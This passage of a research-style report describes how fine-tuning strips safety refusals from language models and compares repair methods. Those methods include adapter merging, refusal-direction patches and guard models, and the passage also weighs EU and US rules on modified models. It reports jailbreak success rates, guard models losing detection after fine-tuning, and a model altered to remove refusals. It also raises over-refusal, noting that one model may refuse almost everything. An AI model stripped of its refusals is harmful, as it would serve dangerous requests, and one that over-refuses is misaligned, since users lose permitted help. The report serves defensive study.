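C is only a rough projection, because it also rescales the update. Hsu and colleagues give an exact version, V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ, but if V is square and has full rank, its columns span every direction, so the exact projection changes nothing. V also reflects the other changes that turned a text predictor into a chatbot, such as learning to follow instructions. *CSULoRA* (2026), which shrinks parts of the update as little as possible instead of replacing whole layers, lists the same weakness. Its "safety subspace" is only a proxy and may be mixed up with unrelated skills.

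The rough version worked well on Llama-2-7B-Chat. It cut the attack success rate from 86.7% to 6.7% after Alpaca training, and from 9.7% to 3.9% after training on harmless conversation summaries. In the summary case, it changed only about 11% of the layers and didn't make the summaries worse. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had lost hardly any refusals after the same summary training, and the repair lowered its attack success rate only from 7.3% to 7.0%, while the summary score fell from 49.0 to 47.6.

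Tests by other teams were less favourable. In Guo, Wu and Yiu's test on the sequence of medicine, law and code, Safe LoRA scored 61.3 for safety, but its task score of 57.8 was the lowest of all the methods they tried.

### Adding a safety update

An organisation can instead train a safety update separately and add it to the domain update:

ΔW = ΔW_domain + λΔW_safety

The number λ sets the strength of the repair. Suppose medical training raises one weight by 0.06 and safety training would raise it by 0.04. With λ = 0.5, the combined change is 0.06 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.08.

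LoRA stores each change as a product BA, which makes it easy to get this sum wrong. If the domain change is 0.2 × 0.3 and the safety change is 0.4 × 0.1, it is tempting to add the B's and the A's separately:

(0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4) × (0.3 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.14

This shortcut multiplies the safety change by λ² instead of λ, so the change contributes only 0.01. The shortcut also creates cross terms of 0.07 that belong to neither update. Paramkusham made this mistake in the first version of the study and corrected it in the second.

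A correct sum still treats every layer alike, including layers where the domain training did no harm. Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMERGE*, therefore use Safe LoRA's similarity test to find the suspicious layers and blend only those with a safety adapter:

ΔW = αΔW_domain + (1 − α)ΔW_safety

The safety adapter was trained on up to 2,500 harmful requests paired with safe answers, and it can be reused for every later task on the same starting model. The table shows accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research papers, and how often Llama Guard marked answers to harmful requests as unsafe. RESTA works on the whole model, subtracting the changes found in a deliberately unsafe model.

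| Method | Llama 2 7B accuracy | Llama 2 7B unsafe | Llama 3.1 8B accuracy | Llama 3.1 8B unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.2% | 5.0% | 74.4% | 11.3% |
| Plain LoRA | 72.6% | 12.5% | 78.8% | 23.5% |
| Refusals mixed in | 71.2% | 12.2% | 78.5% | 11.8% |
| RESTA | 57.1% | 5.8% | 75.7% | 10.3% |
| Safe LoRA | 71.4% | 10.7% | 78.3% | 16.7% |
| Merging some layers | 72.2% | 8.1% | 79.0% | 9.1% |

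Merging gave the best combination of accuracy and safety. RESTA made Llama 2 safer but erased nearly everything it had learned about medicine. Mixing in refusals worked almost as well as merging for Llama 3.1 but did almost nothing for Llama 2, so a method that works on one model may fail on another.

These results may make merging look slightly better than it is, because the team tried several safety adapters and kept the one with the fewest harmful answers. The tests in the table also don't measure whether the repaired models refuse more harmless requests.

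### Repairing a clinical assistant

Seth and colleagues' clinical assistant shows how much the strength of a repair matters. After training on 8,000 consultations, it started to answer questions such as how to make illegal drugs. The team tried three repairs, each at its own calibrated strength.

| Version | HarmBench refusals | AdvBench refusals | Medical exam score | Time to repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
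| Starting model | 87.0% | 96.0% | 52.5% | |
| After clinical training | 57.5% | 81.5% | 50.6% | |
| Safety update added, λ = 0.2 | 72.0% | 86.5% | 50.0% | 2.9 seconds |
| RESTA | 60.0% | 76.5% | 46.5% | 16.6 seconds |
| Merging some layers | 72.0% | 92.0% | 53.1% | 4.3 seconds |

Merging recovered about half of the lost refusals on HarmBench and nearly three quarters of those on AdvBench, without lowering the exam score. RESTA made the model worse on both AdvBench and the exam.

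In a separate run, the team added the safety update at full strength. Refusals fell to 13.5% and the exam score to 20.7%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The update had badly damaged the model's ability both to refuse and to answer. The calibrated version of the same method used λ = 0.2, so an organisation should start with a low strength and check both scores as it increases the strength.

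Even the good repair improved some answers more than others. When asked how a nurse could take controlled drugs from a cabinet without leaving a record, the unrepaired assistant repeated a stock sentence about regulations, while the repaired one refused clearly. The answers to some of the other 17 test questions did not improve in this way.

A repair can also restore general refusals without fixing the risk in the model's actual job. In the same study, a weight repair raised the loan assistant's refusal rate on general harmful requests to 93.5%, above the starting model's 91.5%. The assistant still refused only 4.2% of the fair-lending prompts, and 91.7% of its replies to them were biased. The team then tried steering, which adds a fixed vector to the model's activations while it writes. Steering raised fair-lending refusals to 8.3% and lowered the biased share to 83.3%. Such a model is unfit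 for lending, despite its high general safety score.

### Patching a model that someone else trained

An organisation that downloads an adapted model may have none of the training data. Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, take the direction r that goes with refusal in the starting model's activations and write it into the adapted model's weights:

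W′ = W + αrrᵀΠW

The patch adds α(rᵀΠh)r to a layer's original output h, where the matrix Π keeps the parts of the output that are most active on harmful requests. The added term should be large for harmful requests and close to zero for harmless ones.

In an early test without Π, they patched a medical version of Llama-2-7B-Chat that already refused all 100 plain harmful requests. The success rate of a jailbreak attack that adds an optimised ending to the request fell from 31% to 4%. Using the medical model's own refusal direction lowered it only to 25%. The patch didn't help against every attack, and the success rate of one rose from 1.4% to 2.8%.

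*Safety Direction Adapter* tests a similar patch on many public models. The method extracts one direction from a starting model and attaches it to any model derived from that one, as a small, removable file. Eight models derived from Llama 3.2 1B had lost 4.9 points of safety on average, and the patch added 8.5. It barely changed needless refusals or general skill. On models derived from Qwen3 1.7B, safety gains came with a larger increase in needless refusals, a larger loss of general skill, or both. The Llama averages include a pretrained-only model and one deliberately altered to remove its refusals, so they don't describe harmless fine-tuning alone.

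### Guard models

A guard model can check each request before it reaches the assistant and each answer before it reaches the user. It has its own weights, so training the assistant on discharge letters doesn't change the guard. Suppose the assistant answers 20% of harmful requests and the guard misses 15%. If their mistakes are unrelated, 0.20 × 0.15 = 3% get through. But wording that gets a harmful answer from the assistant may also get past the guard, so the real figure could be higher. Cisco's security model handled more harmful requests safely with a guard than without one.

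A guard also blocks some harmless requests. If 10 of 10,000 requests are harmful and the guard wrongly flags 2% of the others, it blocks about 200 harmless requests to catch at most 10 harmful ones. Doctors who regularly ask about overdoses could be wrongly blocked more often than most users.

Training the guard on hospital text as well can stop it from catching harmful prompts. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) trained three guard models on 2,000 harmless Alpaca examples. The share of harmful prompts refused fell from 85% to zero for IBM's Granite Guardian and from 35% to 5% for WildGuard. Granite Guardian's activations also no longer separated harmful from harmless prompts. The researchers suggest that guards are fragile because they store this distinction in only a few directions.

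Forgetting may be a simpler explanation, since Alpaca teaches a model to write helpful answers, whereas a guard has to produce labels. The test used only 20 harmful prompts and searched for refusal phrases, which is an odd way to score a classifier, and WildGuard refused few of the prompts even before fine-tuning. The experiment shows that unsuitable training can ruin a guard, but not that training on correctly labelled medical requests would do so.

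Hossain, Puppala and colleagues also tried a penalty that protects the important directions during training. It kept Granite Guardian's refusal rate at 75%, but Llama Guard's was only 25%, compared with 15% without the penalty. Leaving the guard's weights unchanged is safer. An organisation that does train its guard should test it on labelled harmful and harmless requests from its own field.

### Which repair to try

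No study tested all of these methods on the same model and data, so the table is only a rough comparison.

| Method | Refusals kept | Task skill kept | Needless refusals | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing risky examples | High if harmful examples were the cause | Mostly | Little evidence | Scoring costs one pass, then retraining |
| Mixing in refusals | Varies by model and amount | Mostly | Little evidence | A set of suitable refusals |
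| SafeGrad | High on poisoned data, moderate on harmless data | Mostly | Little evidence | Two to four times the computing |
| Safe LoRA | Varies widely | Mostly | Little evidence | Seconds, with no data |
| Adding a safety update | Partly, if λ is right | Can collapse if λ is too high | Little evidence | Seconds, plus calibration |
| Merging some layers | Half of the loss or more | Almost fully | Little evidence | One safety adapter, then seconds |
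| Refusal-direction patch | Often improves | Mostly | Depends on the model family | One extraction per starting model |
| Guard model | Doesn't rely on the assistant's refusals | Fully for allowed requests | Adds false alarms | A second model for every request |

The missing evidence on needless refusals is a serious gap, because a model that also refuses harmless requests can still score well on safety. Seth and colleagues took a version of Llama 3.2 3B that code training had made less safe and trained it away from harmful answers. The model then refused 99.1% of harmful requests, up from 13.6% and well above the original model's 78.1%, but it may be refusing almost everything. Another method in their comparison cut a model's maths score to zero. Several training-time defences did barely better than plain training when the team tried them on other model families.

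An organisation that runs its own training could start by mixing a few hundred real refusals into the training data and using its safety instructions only when the model runs. If refusals still fall, it could merge selected layers, which takes little compute. Merging also works on a finished model if the organisation can get the starting model and a safety adapter. An unmodified guard model can then catch some of the remaining failures. The organisation should test each step on harmful requests, harmless requests and the model's real job, and repeat the tests whenever it retrains.

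## Who has to check an adapted model?

At least four parties have some connection to an adapted model, and each knows different things about it.

| Party | What it knows | What it can test |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher of the starting model | The original training data and safety training | The original model, on general requests |
| Adapter | The new data and training settings | Both versions, side by side |
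| Deployer | The users, tools and documents connected to the model | The whole system in real use |
| User | One question and its answer | Little beyond that answer |

A hospital that fine-tunes a model and runs it is both adapter and deployer. The publisher can't test a version that doesn't exist yet, and may never learn that anyone made it. In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg therefore propose that the publisher test the original on standard benchmarks and the adapter test the new version in the setting where people will use it.

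Keeping a copy of the original model also helps trace faults. If the adapted model gives a patient dangerous advice, the hospital can ask the original the same question many times. If the original rarely makes the mistake, the adaptation probably caused it.

A publisher could also test how easily its model loses its refusals, much as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Hacker and Holweg argue for duties of this kind on the grounds that one developer can often reduce a risk more cheaply than many downstream companies can.

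EU law requires publishers to tell companies that build on their models about the intended tasks, the technical requirements and the training data. But according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, publishers of free, open-source models are exempt unless the model is among the most advanced. They must still publish a summary of the training content. A hospital that downloads a free model may therefore receive less information than one that buys access to a closed model.

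### The EU's one-third rule

The EU AI Act assigns most duties for a general-purpose model to its "provider", the party that develops it and puts it on the market under its own name. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain when someone who modifies a model becomes a provider too.

Under the guidelines, a model that generates language normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations. Small models can fall on either side of this threshold. In the guidelines' examples, a model with 0.6 billion weights took 1.3 × 10²³ operations and one with 3.8 billion took 7.5 × 10²². A model that can do only a narrow set of tasks doesn't count, however much compute its training took, so a model that only assigns diagnosis codes might fall outside these rules.

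An adapter becomes a provider only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, meaning the large-scale risks of the most advanced models. The main sign is compute:

modification compute > ⅓ × original training compute

If the adapter can't be expected to know the original figure and can't estimate it, a fixed threshold applies instead. This is a third of 10²³ operations for most models and a third of 10²⁵ for those with systemic risk.

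The Commission's FAQ presents one-third almost as a fixed threshold, but the guidelines call it "indicative". *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, points out that other kinds of change could also make an adapter a provider. The guidelines leave open whether several smaller changes by the same company are counted together.

A model used only inside an organisation can still fall under the rules. The Commission treats it as placed on the market if the organisation uses it in processes that are essential to providing a service to others or that affect people's rights.

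An adapter that becomes a provider has to document its changes, publish a summary of the new training data and have a copyright policy. Only providers of models with systemic risk must also assess and reduce those risks, so an adapter could become a provider without having to test whether its model refuses harmful requests.

### What changed by December 2026

On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can now evaluate models, restrict their sale and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The EU's AI Office sent its first requests for information to model providers on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

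According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus postponed a different set of rules, for high-risk AI systems. ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* adds that the package simplified some duties for smaller organisations. Mayer Brown also mentions guidelines on general-purpose models dated 18 July 2026. The European Commission published its guidelines on 18 July 2025, so the later date is probably a mistake and doesn't refer to a new version.

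### Testing the rule on Thomson's small version

The result of the one-third test can be uncertain, as it is for Thomson Reuters' small legal model. The model card, *Thomson-1.0-Small*, gives 1.63 × 10²³ operations for the "full pipeline", but applying the test also requires the compute used to train the starting model, Qwen3.6-35B.

The guidelines offer a rule of thumb for large language models, in which P is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens:

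C ≈ 6 × P × D

The formula is meant for models that use every weight for each token. Qwen3.6-35B uses only about 3 billion of its 35 billion, so 3 billion is the better value for P. For D, assume 36 trillion tokens, the figure for two of the small models in the guidelines' examples:

6 × (3 × 10⁹) × (36 × 10¹²) ≈ 6.5 × 10²³

A third of that is 2.2 × 10²³, which is more than Thomson's 1.63 × 10²³. The fallback threshold is a third of 10²³, or 3.3 × 10²², and Thomson's figure is almost five times that. Thomson Reuters would therefore be a provider under the fallback test but not under the main one.

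The main test seems to be the right one, because a rough estimate is possible. But Thomson would exceed its threshold too if Alibaba trained the starting model on fewer than about 27 trillion tokens. The guidelines accept estimates that, in the provider's best judgement, are within 30% of the true figure. If the true figure were 30% below this estimate, the threshold would be 1.5 × 10²³ and Thomson would exceed it.

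It is also unclear how much of Thomson's compute counts. For models without systemic risk, the guidelines count only compute that contributes directly to changing the weights. Thomson's continued pretraining used 200 billion tokens, and the same formula gives:

6 × (3 × 10⁹) × (200 × 10⁹) = 3.6 × 10²¹

That is only about 2% of the reported total. The rest may include a lot of computing used to write and grade answers during reinforcement learning, or the total may be an estimate from processor time. The result of the fallback test depends on which computing is counted.

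| Compute counted for Thomson | Main test (2.2 × 10²³) | Fallback test (3.3 × 10²²) |
|---|---|---|
| Reported total, 1.63 × 10²³ | Below | Above |
| Continued pretraining only, 3.6 × 10²¹ | Below | Below |

The Commission's first draft was much stricter. Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission consultation on draft general purpose AI guidelines* describes its fixed threshold of about 3 × 10²¹ operations for modifications. Thomson's continued pretraining alone would have exceeded that.

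Hacker and Holweg argue that a company can also become a provider, regardless of compute, by putting its own name on a general-purpose model and so taking responsibility for it. The fictional Prompt Company would become a provider by calling a model "PromptCompany-GPT", but not by calling it "UnicornGPT". On this reading, the name "Thomson" could be enough. The argument extends a rule about high-risk systems to general-purpose models, and a court might not accept it.

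### A day of LoRA training

Most adaptations are nowhere near these thresholds. The guidelines use a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second for an H100 graphics processor and assume that training achieves half of it. One H100 running for a day then performs:

86,400 × (989 × 10¹²) × 0.5 ≈ 4.3 × 10¹⁹ operations

A hospital would have to run it for more than two years to reach even the lower, fallback threshold.

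A short fine-tuning run can still make a model much less safe. In Seth and colleagues' tests, one LoRA pass on harmless code removed most of Llama 3.2 3B's refusals. The stage that changed the values of Thomson's large version took 210 of roughly 88,000 processor-hours, but it more than tripled the model's failures on the company's safety tests.

### High-risk uses and medical devices

For many organisations, legal duties depend more on what they use a model for than on how much training it had. Under the AI Act, a company that starts using a general AI system for a high-risk purpose becomes the provider of a high-risk system. Hacker and Holweg's examples include credit scoring and screening job applicants, even if a person checks the result. Once the postponed rules apply, a bank with an assistant like the one Seth and colleagues trained on loan decisions could therefore face a provider's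 duties after very little fine-tuning.

Retraining a high-risk system can require a new assessment if it affects compliance with the rules or changes the system's purpose. Changes that the provider planned and assessed in advance are exempt. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) doubt that this exemption can cover much fine-tuning. They know of no technique that can guarantee in advance how much a given amount of training will change a model's behaviour.

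US medical-device rules offer a practical way round this problem. A manufacturer can ask the Food and Drug Administration to approve a plan for future changes along with the device. The plan describes the changes, the tests the manufacturer will run after each one, and the risks. Retraining within the plan doesn't need a new application, but a change outside it may need one if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The manufacturer commits to a test and a pass mark, so it doesn't have to predict the retrained model's exact behaviour.

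These rules apply only if the software counts as a medical device. A model that suggests diagnoses may well qualify, but one that drafts appointment letters probably doesn't.

### California and New York

California's law on frontier models, SB 53, covers models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) says the total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes. By the estimate above, training Thomson's small version and its starting model took about 8 × 10²³ operations in total, less than 1% of the threshold.

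If the original training and the fine-tuning are counted together, even an hour of fine-tuning a model already over 10²⁶ operations produces another model over the threshold. The law applies to whoever "trained or initiated the training" of such a model, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, so whether brief fine-tuning counts is open to argument. The strictest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, avoided the problem by covering a fine-tuned version of a large model only if the fine-tuning itself took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, according to a California Assembly analysis.

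New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also targets models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Neither state's law is likely to affect an organisation that adapts a model of 8 billion weights.

### Is compute a sensible trigger?

The Commission's best argument for compute is that a company can estimate it before training starts and a regulator can check it without running the model. Measuring it relative to the original model's training compute also treats large and small models alike, because the same training data needs more compute on a larger model. Compute suits the duties at stake, which mainly concern documentation and copyright, because a very large modification has probably used a lot of new data.

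A compute threshold works much less well as a trigger for safety tests. Some of the most damaging changes in earlier sections took very little training, and compression, which can remove most of a model's refusals, may take none. Hacker and Holweg would combine a compute threshold with a review of the risks that a change creates or increases. They note that fine-tuning an advanced model on hate speech could make it far more dangerous with little compute.

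Pacchiardi and colleagues consider measuring the change in behaviour directly. One of their methods scores both models on several broad abilities and adds up the differences:

d = Σ |original score − adapted score|

The other compares the models' answers to individual test questions and corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If two models agree 80% of the time and their accuracy alone would produce 60% agreement, κ is 0.5. A value of 1 means they always agree. The first method detects broad changes in ability, and the second can detect narrow ones in a chosen field.

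Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer to use changes in ability to decide whether a general-purpose model has become a new one, but this would miss much of the change in refusals. Seth and colleagues' clinical model, for example, lost many of its refusals while its exam score barely changed. Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge that a model's tendencies can change while its abilities stay the same, and suggest measuring both. They regard the threshold as a policy choice and don't propose one. A rule that requires testing only when behaviour has changed is also circular, because whoever adapts the model would have to test it to find out whether the rule applies.

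### Should every adaptation be retested?

Khan and colleagues' mixed results suggest that nobody can reliably predict which adapted versions will stop refusing harmful requests, which is the reason to retest every version. A developer's test of the original model is therefore weak evidence about an adapted one. Whoever adapts the model is also the only party sure to have the original, the adapted version and the new data.

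However, a universal rule would require the same effort for very different risks. A model that can only return a diagnosis code can't explain how to make a weapon, and a determined attacker has better models to choose from. The rule would also need to define adaptation clearly, since a new prompt or document store can change behaviour without any training. If each update required an expensive test, a small clinic might keep using an outdated model instead of correcting it.

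Most of the cost of a check is staff time. Suppose a clinic tests both versions of its model on 300 harmful requests, 300 harmless ones and 200 cases from its own work. A guard model scores the 1,600 answers, and two staff members each read 300 of them, at a minute per answer. This takes ten hours in total and costs €600 at €60 an hour. Computing for a small model might add a few euros. Doctors would also have to write the 200 cases before the first check.

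A clinic that retrains once a year could afford that. A company with 20 models and three updates a year would pay €36,000 for the reading alone, and more if it served users in several languages. It could save money by running the full test only on models that write free text or use tools, and checking the others mainly for accuracy and for attacks hidden in their input.

Hacker and Holweg favour simpler compliance for small firms but would leave their liability unchanged. They argue that a company that substantially modifies a model becomes its "manufacturer" under the EU's revised product liability rules and may have to pay for harm caused by a defect. The Commission's guidelines don't cover liability, so a company whose modification falls below the compute threshold can still face such a claim.
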